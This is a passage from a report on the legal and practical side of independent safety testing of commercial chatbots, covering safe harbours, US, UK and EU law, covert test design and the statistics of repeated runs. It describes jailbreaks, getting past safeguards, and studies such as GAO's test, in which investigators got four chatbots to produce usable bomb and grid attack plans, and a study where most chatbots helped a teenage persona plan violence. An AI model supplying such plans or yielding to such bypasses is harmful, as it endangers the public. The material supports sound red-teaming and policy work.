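Rules can also change during a project. OpenAI promises American users 30 days' notice of changes that materially hurt them, but a funded study can last for years. A tester should at least keep a dated copy of the terms in force on each day of testing.

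### What the 2024 review found, and what has changed

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They checked what access each gave researchers, whether it paid outsiders for reporting security flaws, whether it protected them from lawsuits, and how it handled suspensions. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their policies. The reviewers found an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, but not at the other four.

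Several companies had safe harbours, which are promises to protect good-faith testers who follow stated rules. But these mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into another user's account. They usually didn't protect someone who got a model to produce hate speech or abusive images. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This gives little protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass the company, because the company can decide afterwards that the researcher acted in bad faith.

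OpenAI responded to an early draft of the paper by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for wider protection. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The brief comes from several of the same researchers and draws on the same review, so it isn't independent confirmation. The brief adds that many AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but had kept the promise unevenly.

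The most recent policies are better in some respects. Anthropic now tells users how to appeal a suspension, and it has two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, where people can apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI now explicitly permits benchmarking. These changes help testers who are willing to apply or whose work doesn't involve attacking the safeguards, but they do little for someone who wants to jailbreak a released model without asking.

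OpenAI's position is particularly confusing because its 2024 extension conflicts with its later ban on unsolicited safety testing. A researcher who relies on the extension should get written confirmation before testing that it still applies and overrides the ban. This requires telling OpenAI about the test, which rules out covert testing.

### Promises not to sue and promises not to ban

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue. The developer would treat good-faith research as authorised under American computer misuse law, drop any claim that the researcher had unlawfully bypassed technical protections, and waive the parts of its own terms that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith. The second, a technical safe harbour,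 is a promise not to penalise the researcher's account. The developer would make reasonable efforts to avoid suspending researchers, hear appeals openly, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

A tester needs the developer to promise both not to sue over the testing and not to suspend the tester's account for it. Without the second promise, the tester could lose access in the middle of a study. Testers had some reason to fear legal trouble. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had in effect hacked ChatGPT to build its case. A developer's promise not to sue covers only its own civil claims, so it can't prevent a criminal prosecution.

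In return, testers would stay within the agreed systems, avoid disrupting the service, and leave other people's data alone. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The protection would cover research into every kind of behaviour the usage policy forbids, including bias and dangerous advice. A developer could not limit research because it was bad for business.

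Longpre and colleagues propose that developers should not have the final say on whether a tester acted in good faith. In a lawsuit, the tester would have to justify the work in court. For decisions about account access, they offer two options. Trusted universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant, much as the University of Michigan acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, developers could let anyone test and hear appeals after a suspension, ideally with an outside reviewer.

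With advance approval, a developer might accept only a few friendly institutions, as the paper partly concedes. Advance approval could also spoil covert tests if approved researchers had to use marked accounts. Appeals avoid that problem, but a tester may lose weeks waiting for a decision, and the model can change in that time.

### The protection on offer

HackerOne, a company that helps organisations find security flaws, published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in 2026. MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems* describes the framework as a standard way for HackerOne's customers to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems and protect the testers legally. Customers can use it alongside an earlier HackerOne safe harbour for ordinary software. Rob Enderle, an outside analyst quoted in the article, said AI needs its own version because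 the flaw might be an unintended bias or a way past a safety feature, which doesn't fit the usual idea of a software bug. With a standard text, companies don't each have to draft their own and researchers don't have to compare them. Adoption is voluntary, so the framework doesn't protect someone testing the systems of a developer that hasn't adopted it.

Developers' own programmes are narrower, and work done under them has the developer's agreement. Anthropic's verification programmes are for people whose work triggers its real-time filters, and each has its own eligibility rules. An approved security specialist gets adjusted safeguards, which help in defending a company's network but don't give general permission to probe Claude and publish the results. OpenAI can grant exceptions to certain partners case by case. It considers who the partner is and what safeguards are in place, may require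 a written agreement, and limits the exception to the approved use.

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their released models. They also agree not to retaliate legally or technically for testing or for publishing the findings. The commitment concerns "systemic risks", meaning very large harms such as help with biological weapons, so it might not protect a study of everyday bias. Evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms are much better for evaluators than a contract like OpenAI's, which lets the developer approve publication. But developers select the evaluators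 from people who apply, so the code offers no clear protection to someone who tests without applying.

Legislators could extend protection to people whom no developer has chosen. Brundage and colleagues recommended in January 2026 that policymakers and developers create "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. They would protect only those who followed established best practices, and they said the protection should not create a "liability gap", which presumably means that people harmed by a careless test could still seek compensation. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, concerns auditors whom developers hire.

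Davidson and colleagues suggest a simpler reform, a standard "Research Use" addendum to every developer's terms, modelled on academic software licences. It would permit genuine research, including on sensitive subjects, with appropriate ethical oversight. This would suit universities, which already have ethics committees, but most newsrooms and campaign groups don't have them. An addendum written for academics could therefore exclude some of the people who have produced the most influential tests.

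### Whether malicious users would claim protection

Developers can object that criminals would call themselves researchers to gain protection. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, judged afterwards, whatever they called themselves. Someone who extracted instructions for a weapon and never reported the flaw would have broken the conditions and would not be protected. They would still be subject to the law, and the developer would still have a duty to prevent misuse.

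This reply seems right for the legal promise. The threat of a lawsuit from an AI company is unlikely to be what deters a poisoner, so the company loses little deterrence by promising not to sue people who meet strict conditions. An honest researcher with a salary and a house has much more reason to fear a lawsuit.

The reply is weaker for the technical promise. Much of the harm from a jailbreak happens while the account is open, and the developer can't undo it by discovering six weeks later that the user acted in bad faith. A developer that had promised never to suspend anyone who claimed to be doing research would be slower to stop a real attack. Longpre and colleagues accept that distinguishing researchers from malicious users is the hard part. Their appeals option answers most of the objection, because the developer can still suspend a suspicious account at once, as long as it restores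 the account if the tester turns out to be honest.

They also sketch a system in which researchers register their plans in advance. Such a system could still allow covert testing if, for example, a university held the sealed, dated plan and showed it to the developer only if the developer closed the researcher's account. A criminal could file a false plan, but would have to give a real name to an institution that could check it, which most criminals would rather avoid.

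A company that wants to copy a model by training on its answers, which is called distillation, could easily claim to be running a large evaluation, and the Chinese developers in the House report had already used fraudulent accounts. But a safe harbour for safety research doesn't have to permit anyone to train a competing model. Developers could keep their ban on doing so, limit the number of questions a protected tester may send, and still let the tester attack the safeguards. A study like the pharmacists' needs 2,000 answers, far too few to train a rival to ChatGPT.

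Invited or government evaluators are usually better suited to testing the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons. That is a reason to exclude a few subjects from a safe harbour, but it does not justify a general ban on unsolicited safety testing, which would also forbid people from checking whether a chatbot gives bad advice about medicines.

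## Laws that can reach an uninvited tester

An uninvited tester risks losing an account, and faces a smaller risk of being sued and a still smaller risk of being prosecuted. To win damages, a developer has to persuade a court that the tester broke a legal duty, and usually that the breach caused a loss. The state normally brings criminal cases and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which often includes proving what the tester knew or intended. Courts have rarely applied any of these laws to AI testing, so the closest guides are cases about product reviews and web scraping.

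### Breach of contract

Breach of contract is the easiest claim for a developer to bring. The developer has to show that the tester accepted the terms and broke them, which account records and server logs may prove. To win more than a token sum, it also has to show a loss. A few thousand questions from a paying customer cost the developer very little, so any large loss will probably come from customers who leave after reading the results.

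X Corp., which runs the social network X, tried to recover that kind of loss in 2023, when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. CCDH, a nonprofit, had scraped posts and published reports criticising what the company left online. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, reasoning that advertisers had left because of what CCDH published, not because it had scraped posts. X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to prove the reports false. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*, the institute and three civil liberties groups had urged the court not to let companies use contract claims to punish criticism.

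X appealed. At the hearing, one appeal judge questioned its claim for contract damages and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, and judges' questions do not always predict their decision.

An older case supports the same conclusion. Reporters for the American broadcaster ABC used false CVs to get jobs at Food Lion, a supermarket chain, and secretly filmed how it handled meat. A jury awarded Food Lion more than $5.5 million in punitive damages. In 1999 an appeals court cut the company's award to $2 and refused damages for the effects of the broadcast because Food Lion had not proved defamation.

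But a breach can still be expensive. The data company hiQ Labs scraped LinkedIn profiles for its own products and used contractors who set up fake accounts. A federal judge held in November 2022 that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site. LinkedIn objected to commercial use of its data, not to criticism. A rival that tests a model in order to copy it is much closer to hiQ's position than to CCDH's.

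Even a weak lawsuit costs money to defend. California's anti-SLAPP law helped CCDH. It allows early dismissal of suits aimed at public debate, and the plaintiff usually has to pay the defendant's legal fees if the suit is dismissed this way. Not every state has such a law. In Britain and the European Union, courts can refuse to enforce standard terms that are unfair to consumers, but someone who tests for a living may not count as a consumer.

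### Clauses that forbid reviews

A company may also try to restrict what customers publish. Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, used a clause that told customers not to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. It invoked the clause against a magazine that had compared its firewall with competitors' products, and New York's attorney general sued. In *People v. Network Associates* (2003), a New York court ordered the company to stop using the clause because its reference to "rules and regulations" could deceive customers into thinking that the law itself banned reviews. The court did not decide that every ban on publishing benchmarks is invalid.

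The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that bar individual customers from publishing reviews or performance assessments, or that penalise them for doing so. The Federal Trade Commission and the states enforce the Act. Anthropic's ban on conduct that causes it "reputational harms" would therefore probably be void against an individual customer who published an honest review.

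The Act protects individuals who are parties to a contract, so it may not cover a newsroom or nonprofit that opened the account in its own name. Companies can still sue for defamation and protect trade secrets. The Act also covers the review but not the method used to produce it, so a developer could still enforce a ban on automated collection even if it could not suppress the resulting review.

### Computer misuse

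The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids people to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed the access they have. Federal prosecutors can bring charges, and a developer can sue, though usually only if it lost at least $5,000 in a year. For decades, testers feared that breaking a website's terms might make their access unauthorised.

The Supreme Court largely removed that fear in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to search a licence plate database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not broken the Act, because it covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse access they already have. By this reasoning, a chatbot customer who asks a forbidden question probably does not break the Act, but one who finds a way into other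 customers' conversations probably does. The Court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can.

*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is closer to AI testing. Several researchers, including Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper set out the five designs for algorithm audits, wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to study discrimination. They asked a court to rule that the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevented the government from prosecuting them. A federal judge in Washington decided that breaking a consumer website's terms would not violate the Act, and so dismissed the case without ruling on the free speech question. Other courts may follow this ruling but don't have to.

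The risk rises once a developer tells a particular tester to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address. A tester who opens a new account after an automatic suspension has a better argument than one who does so after a lawyer's letter.

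In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing for a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, where the tester uses the findings mainly to improve safety or security. Under the policy, merely breaking terms of service should not lead to charges either, such as by creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites. A study of biased medical advice might not count as security research, though the guidance on terms of service would still help. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or developers, and the department can withdraw it, so testers should check that it is still in force.

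Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, with a maximum sentence of two years. It was written without a defence for research or the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at one for security researchers. Until one is in force, a tester in Britain has to rely mainly on the argument that an ordinary customer is authorised to send prompts. In a 2006 case about a teenager who had sent a former employer about five million emails, however, the High Court held that a company's implied consent to receive email did not extend to messages sent to overwhelm its system.

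A 2013 directive requires European Union countries to criminalise illegal access to computer systems, but its preamble says that breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. National laws still differ. In 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000 after he found a password in a company's software, used it to open a database and reported that customers' data was exposed. Most chatbot testers never need to use a password that nobody gave them, as he did.

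### Copyright and technical barriers

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally prohibits bypassing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024) explains. An injured company can sue, and a court can award $200 to $2,500 per act without proof of loss. If a court counted every jailbreak prompt as a separate act, 5,000 prompts could cost a tester between $1 million and $12.5 million. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so a nonprofit researcher is unlikely to be prosecuted.

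Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the DMCA's anti-hacking rule on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In the 2024 round, researchers and security groups asked for an exemption to cover "trustworthiness" research on generative AI, such as testing for bias and harmful outputs. The federal telecommunications agency supported the idea, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against it and suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the request failed.

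The refusal was better news for testers than it sounds. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register concluded that the researchers did not need an exemption, because the methods they described do not appear to break section 1201. She considered three kinds of barrier:

- **Accounts:** A password system does control access, and hacking it could break the law. But someone who opens a new account after a ban is using valid credentials, and most district courts have held that this is not circumvention.
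- **Rate limits:** A cap on how fast a customer can send prompts requires the customer to hold back, not to supply something such as a password. Slowing down after an error message is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it. The Register also doubted that switching internet addresses would count, though she had little evidence on the point.
- **Safeguards:** Filters and safety training do not work like a lock, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets through them anyway. A jailbreak prompt may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but nothing before the Register indicated that the system processes it differently from any other prompt.

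The Register also found little evidence that section 1201 had stopped anyone's research. Southen, the artist Midjourney banned, had opened more accounts and finished his project, and there was no evidence that the company had threatened him with a section 1201 claim. Another team had cut back its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because it feared suspension, but had not mentioned the law. She concluded that developers inhibit such research through their control of their own platforms, which a copyright exemption would not change.

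The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called this reasoning good news. The reasoning gives a tester a strong argument but not immunity, because the Register stressed that her finding was "not an approval of this conduct", and a court could disagree with her or see different evidence. She also considered only hosted systems.

Companies keep trying to use section 1201 against scraping. Google sued SerpApi, which scrapes its search results, and in July 2026 a judge dismissed the case but left Google free to refile, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201*. Reddit has brought a similar suit against SerpApi and others. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Stoltz (2026) argues in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* that researchers and journalists need new tools to make sense of the mass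 of material online. These cases matter to testers who scrape a chatbot's website because they may show how far courts accept the Register's narrow reading.

The next round has begun. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions for new exemptions were due by 24 August 2026, and the Office has grouped the proposals into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and supporters can reply until 22 March. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. They will probably include the one for security research, which Blaze and Bellovin petitioned to renew, because the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The security research exemption covers work on lawfully acquired devices or with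 the system owner's permission, so it gives little protection to someone testing a hosted chatbot uninvited.

Britain and the EU have similar rules against circumvention. They also give the lawful user of a program a right to observe, study and test how it works, and a contract cannot remove that right. Legislators wrote it for people who have a copy of the software, so it may not extend to the customer of a chatbot that runs on the developer's computers.

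### Defamation and product disparagement

A developer can sue for defamation if a tester publishes something false that damages its reputation. If the false statement is about the product itself, the claim may be product disparagement, which in American law usually requires proof of a specific financial loss. A well-known developer would probably also have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the tester knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

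*Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984) shows how far this protects honest mistakes. In 1970 Consumer Reports reviewed a Bose loudspeaker and wrote that the sound of individual instruments tended to wander "about the room". The listeners had heard the sound move along the wall between the speakers. A trial judge found the sentence false, decided that the engineer responsible must have known it, and awarded Bose about $115,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the magazine, holding that appeal judges must examine the evidence of malice for themselves and that choosing inaccurate words to describe a real observation did not prove malice. A tester who sincerely misdescribes a chatbot's failure would have similar protection, but one who knowingly presents an old model's failures as the current model's would not.

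X's dispute with Media Matters, a left-leaning American watchdog, shows how a company can attack the design of a test. Media Matters reported in 2023 that advertisements on X had appeared beside extremist posts. X alleged that the group had set up an unrepresentative account and refreshed it until advertisements appeared beside such posts. Testers who repeat a prompt until a model fails can expect the same complaint. The best answer is to publish how many attempts they made.

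X also sued abroad. It had pursued defamation claims in several places for 15 months before Media Matters tried to bring them together in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters' Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025). In December 2025 an appeals court lifted an order that had blocked the Irish case because Media Matters had waited too long, not because the court thought the article defamatory (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign libel judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards, but a publisher must still pay to defend the case and can lose assets it holds abroad.

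English defamation law is harder on the tester. A company must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss, but the tester has to prove a defence, such as truth or a reasonable belief that publishing was in the public interest. Peer-reviewed articles in academic journals are protected unless the author acted with malice. Defamation law varies across the EU, but a 2024 directive requires member countries to allow early dismissal of manifestly unfounded suits against public participation. The directive applies to cross-border cases, and countries had until May 2026 to put it into national law.

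### Leaked records

In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call between two teachers' union officials, because the information was true and of public concern and the host had played no part in the recording. An evaluator who receives leaked safety test results can make the same argument, but probably not if they asked an employee to copy the files or supplied a password for copying them.

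The Court expressly did not decide whether this protection covers trade secrets. In the United States, the owner of a trade secret can sue someone who uses or discloses it while knowing, or having reason to know, that another person obtained it improperly. Deliberate theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime. The case for publishing a leaked report that a model gives dangerous advice is much stronger than the case for publishing leaked source code, which could help a competitor and is of little use to the public. EU law makes an exception for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest, and Britain has a similar principle. Trade secret law in the United States and Europe generally lets people study a product that anyone can buy to learn how it works, so testing such a product is different from using a leak.

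Personal data creates a separate problem because the people it describes have rights even if the developer behaved badly. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, an evaluator needs a lawful reason to hold or analyse such data, and faces tighter rules for health and criminal records. Both systems make allowances for journalism and academic work, but the allowances vary by country. In Britain it is also a crime to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. Journalists and academics have a defence if they planned to publish and reasonably believed that the public interest justified obtaining or disclosing the data.

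### Content that is illegal to produce

A tester may lawfully request most kinds of harmful output and record the results. Sexual images of children are the main exception, because a tester who shows that a model will make one may have committed a serious crime. US federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child, and it has no exemption for AI testers. A narrow defence to a possession charge protects someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them, but it is not a sound basis for planning a study. In Britain, making such an image carries a maximum sentence of ten years. EU countries also criminalise producing and possessing this material, though their laws differ somewhat on images that involve no real child.

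These laws prevent honest people from checking whether a safeguard works. To address this, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill in November 2025 that would let ministers authorise selected AI developers and child protection organisations to test models for child sexual abuse material. The scheme would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Independent researchers and newsrooms would still risk prosecution, because the scheme protects only bodies the government has approved. Even an approved body should confirm that the rules are in force and that its authorisation covers the planned test.

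Others can work with an approved body or use a method that never produces the images. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University looked for abuse images in LAION-5B, a public list of billions of links to pictures that developers had used to train image generators. They compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with those of known abuse images and, with help from a Canadian child protection organisation, confirmed more than 1,000 abuse images. The search revealed a fault in the training data but could not measure how readily a particular model would produce new material.

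In the UK, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or view information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. A working bomb recipe from a chatbot could qualify. Since 2019 the Act has specified that journalism and academic research can count as a reasonable excuse. Someone testing for a campaign group or as a hobby would have to persuade a court that their purpose was also a reasonable excuse.

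### A worked example

Suppose a researcher opens and pays for several accounts under invented names, runs a script that sends 5,000 prompts to a chatbot, and publishes the failures. Some prompts are jailbreaks, but none asks for material that is illegal to possess. The developer has never contacted the researcher. The table gives a rough judgement of the legal risk at each step.

| Step | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
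|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | **Criminal:** low after *Van Buren*. **Civil:** low, since the developer loses little. **Account:** high if discovered | **Criminal:** low, but with no clear research defence. **Civil:** low. **Account:** high if discovered | **Criminal:** low, though national laws vary. **Civil:** low. **Account:** high if discovered |
| 5,000 automated prompts | **Criminal:** low. **Civil:** low to moderate, for breach of contract or a weak section 1201 claim. **Account:** high | **Criminal:** low unless the script disrupts the service. **Civil:** low. **Account:** high | **Criminal:** low unless the script disrupts the service. **Civil:** low. **Account:** high |
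| Publishing the failures | **Criminal:** very low. **Civil:** low if accurate, though a suit could be costly. **Account:** moderate | **Criminal:** very low. **Civil:** moderate, because the researcher must prove a defence. **Account:** moderate | **Criminal:** low, though some countries still have criminal defamation. **Civil:** varies by country. **Account:** moderate |

The researcher can lower these risks with simple precautions. The script should send prompts slowly enough to stay within the published limits, which also lets the researcher answer any charge of disrupting the service. The accounts should use invented details that belong to no real person, because using someone else's identity could itself be a crime. If the developer sends a letter demanding that the testing stop, the researcher should stop and consult a lawyer before opening another account. The published report should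 state the dates, the number of attempts and the exact wording of any claim about the product.

Suppose an employee of the developer sends the researcher internal test results and 10,000 customer conversations. In the United States, *Bartnicki* would probably protect an accurate article about the test results if the researcher had not encouraged the leak. The developer could still sue over trade secrets, so the civil risk rises from low to moderate or high. In Britain, keeping or publishing the conversations could be a crime unless the researcher has a defence. In the EU, the main new risk is action by a data protection regulator or a claim by the customers.

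The researcher should therefore keep the leaked file separate from the experiment and take legal advice before analysing it. The test results may be worth publishing without the customers' conversations. If the researcher uses a password from the file to log in to the developer's internal systems, it becomes a hacking case in all three places, and the researcher can no longer rely on the argument that an ordinary customer may send prompts.

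## Testing chatbots through ordinary user accounts

An ordinary account lets a tester see what a customer would see, with the chatbot's filters and standing instructions in place. Almost anyone can get one alarming answer this way, but finding out how often the chatbot gives such answers, and to which users, takes much more planning.

### Building a covert test

The tester first needs an account that matches the users being studied, because a chatbot may respond differently depending on the user's age, country, subscription or past conversations. A new adult account, for example, is a poor way to check protections for teenagers. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tests AI products through its Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* explains that the institute sets up accounts with a specific age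 and has staff and child-safety experts hold the conversations, instead of scripting a persona over an API. This is slower but comes closer to the product a teenager would use, though the institute accepts that a researcher with a test account still isn't a teenager.

The tester then invents a persona for the account and writes prompts that such a person might send. With a fixed script, the tester can put the same questions to several chatbots. Vilcarino (2025), in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*, describes a script from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the nonprofit that X sued. Its researchers posed as three 13-year-olds and sent ChatGPT 20 predetermined prompts as each one. CCDH's *Fake Friend* (2025) lists prompts in an appendix, which helps others repeat the test.

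Real users react to the answers they get, which a script can't do. A tester who improvises can follow up a vague answer or try again after a refusal, but the result then depends partly on the tester's skill and patience.

Before seeing any answers, the tester should decide how many times to run the test and what will count as a failure. A rule such as "recommends more than the maximum dose" leaves less room for argument than "harmful". Ideally, two people score each answer without knowing which chatbot wrote it. If a layperson can't tell whether an answer is dangerous, an expert has to check it. The tester also needs to keep every prompt and answer, with the dates and account settings, because critics can fairly ask how many unsuccessful attempts came before the publicized result.

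### The US government's test of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran its covert test in spring 2026 and released the results in November. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the agency how people could misuse commercial AI tools to threaten national security and the economy. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb attack and an attack on the electrical grid. It identified the four most popular platforms in April 2026 from usage statistics.

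GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. It randomly labeled the platforms A to D, so readers cannot tell from the published results which company's product did what. Investigators ran the test once on each platform, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported.

All four platforms produced information that GAO judged usable in an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted every time by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them with what GAO describes as common techniques.

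According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), one company's representatives discussed more than 300 prompts with GAO. They said that about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, replied that the investigators had still got the information they wanted.

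Both descriptions can be accurate, because the company counted prompts and GAO counted attempts. Attempts seem the better unit for this kind of threat, since an attacker can keep asking and needs only one usable plan. The thirds the company reported also add up to nearly all the answers, so very few could have been openly harmful. Either rounding hides those few, or answers that looked harmless individually were useful together.

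The expert checks are probably the best part of the design. Chatbots can sound confident when they are wrong, and an investigator with no training in explosives might not notice. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad. Walsh said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

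These checks don't establish how much the chatbots helped. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms assembled it into plans within hours, when the work would otherwise take weeks or months. GAO could find out whether the products would supply a plan without a comparison group, but to measure the time saved, it would have needed other investigators to attempt the same task without AI. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a study that made this kind of comparison. In that study, commissioned by Britain's AI Security Institute, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, half of them with AI tools and half without.

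The investigators were also adults who worked hard to defeat the safeguards. A terrorist could realistically do the same, though terrorists presumably vary in skill, and GAO notes that the time needed depends on the user's experience. The results have little bearing on what a chatbot would tell an ordinary customer who accepts the first refusal.

### What one run can establish

If a chatbot's safeguards fail in a test that is run only once, the tester has proved that they can fail but still knows very little about how often they do. For one failure in one run, the 95% confidence interval is 2.5% to 100%, which is the range of underlying failure rates reasonably compatible with the result.

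The 95% interval for a chatbot's failure rate conventionally leaves out 2.5% at each end. If the chatbot fails in all of *n* independent runs, the lower limit is therefore the rate *L* at which the chance of that result, *Lⁿ*, is 0.025. *L* is 2.5% after one failure in one run and 69.2% after ten failures in ten runs.

| Number of runs | Range if every run fails | Range if half the runs fail | Range if no run fails |
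|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% to 100% | Not possible | 0% to 97.5% |
| 10 | 69.2% to 100% | 18.7% to 81.3% | 0% to 30.8% |
| 20 | 83.2% to 100% | 27.2% to 72.8% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 100 | 96.4% to 100% | 39.8% to 60.2% | 0% to 3.6% |

The last column shows the risk of publishing a favorable result after too few runs. A chatbot that behaves well in ten runs could still fail almost a third of the time, and even 100 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 3.6%. At that rate, a chatbot with millions of users would fail very often.

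GAO cautioned that the sample in its chatbot test was not statistically significant, according to *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), a machine-run comparison of news coverage.

The four results together support a stronger claim than any one of them. Assuming the tests were independent, the average failure rate across the four platforms was probably at least 40% under GAO's conditions. If it had been below about 40%, there would have been less than a 2.5% chance of all four failing. GAO's conditions included skilled investigators, up to 12 hours of effort and the two chosen scenarios, so the estimate doesn't apply to would-be attackers in general.

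Nobody can rank the platforms from these results, even if the names behind the letters leak, because each platform was tested once and failed. If one platform fails in 40% of attempts and another in 90%, there is a 36% chance that both will fail one test each and look equally bad.

The platforms are also hard to rank because each was tested on only one of the two scenarios. If a bomb plan is easier to obtain than a grid plan, the platforms given the bomb scenario would be more likely to fail, even with equally good safeguards. Random assignment kept GAO from choosing which platforms got which scenario, but two platforms per scenario were too few to make the comparison fair. To rank all four, GAO would have had to run both scenarios many times on each. A tester needs about 100 runs per platform to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 40% failure rate and a 60% one. At up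 to 12 hours a run, that could take 1,200 hours per platform for one scenario.

Repeated runs help only if they are reasonably independent. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may carry a failure over into the next run, so testers should normally use a fresh account or clear the history. They should also keep the method fixed. If a tester learns a trick in the third run and uses it in the next seven, the ten runs don't measure a single failure rate.

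Repeating a question is also different from asking more questions. The pharmacists' association in the earlier example asks about 200 drug combinations ten times each. The repeats can distinguish dangers the chatbot always misses from those it misses occasionally, but more repeats wouldn't show how it handles any other combination.

### Ten chatbots and a teenage persona

CCDH and CNN tested more chatbots than GAO did, with a much simpler persona. Their researchers created accounts posing as 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Between November and December 2025, they put 18 scenarios about violent attacks to ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

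For each answer, the researchers recorded whether the chatbot assisted the user or refused, and whether it discouraged violence. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only My AI and Claude refused more than half the time, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses.

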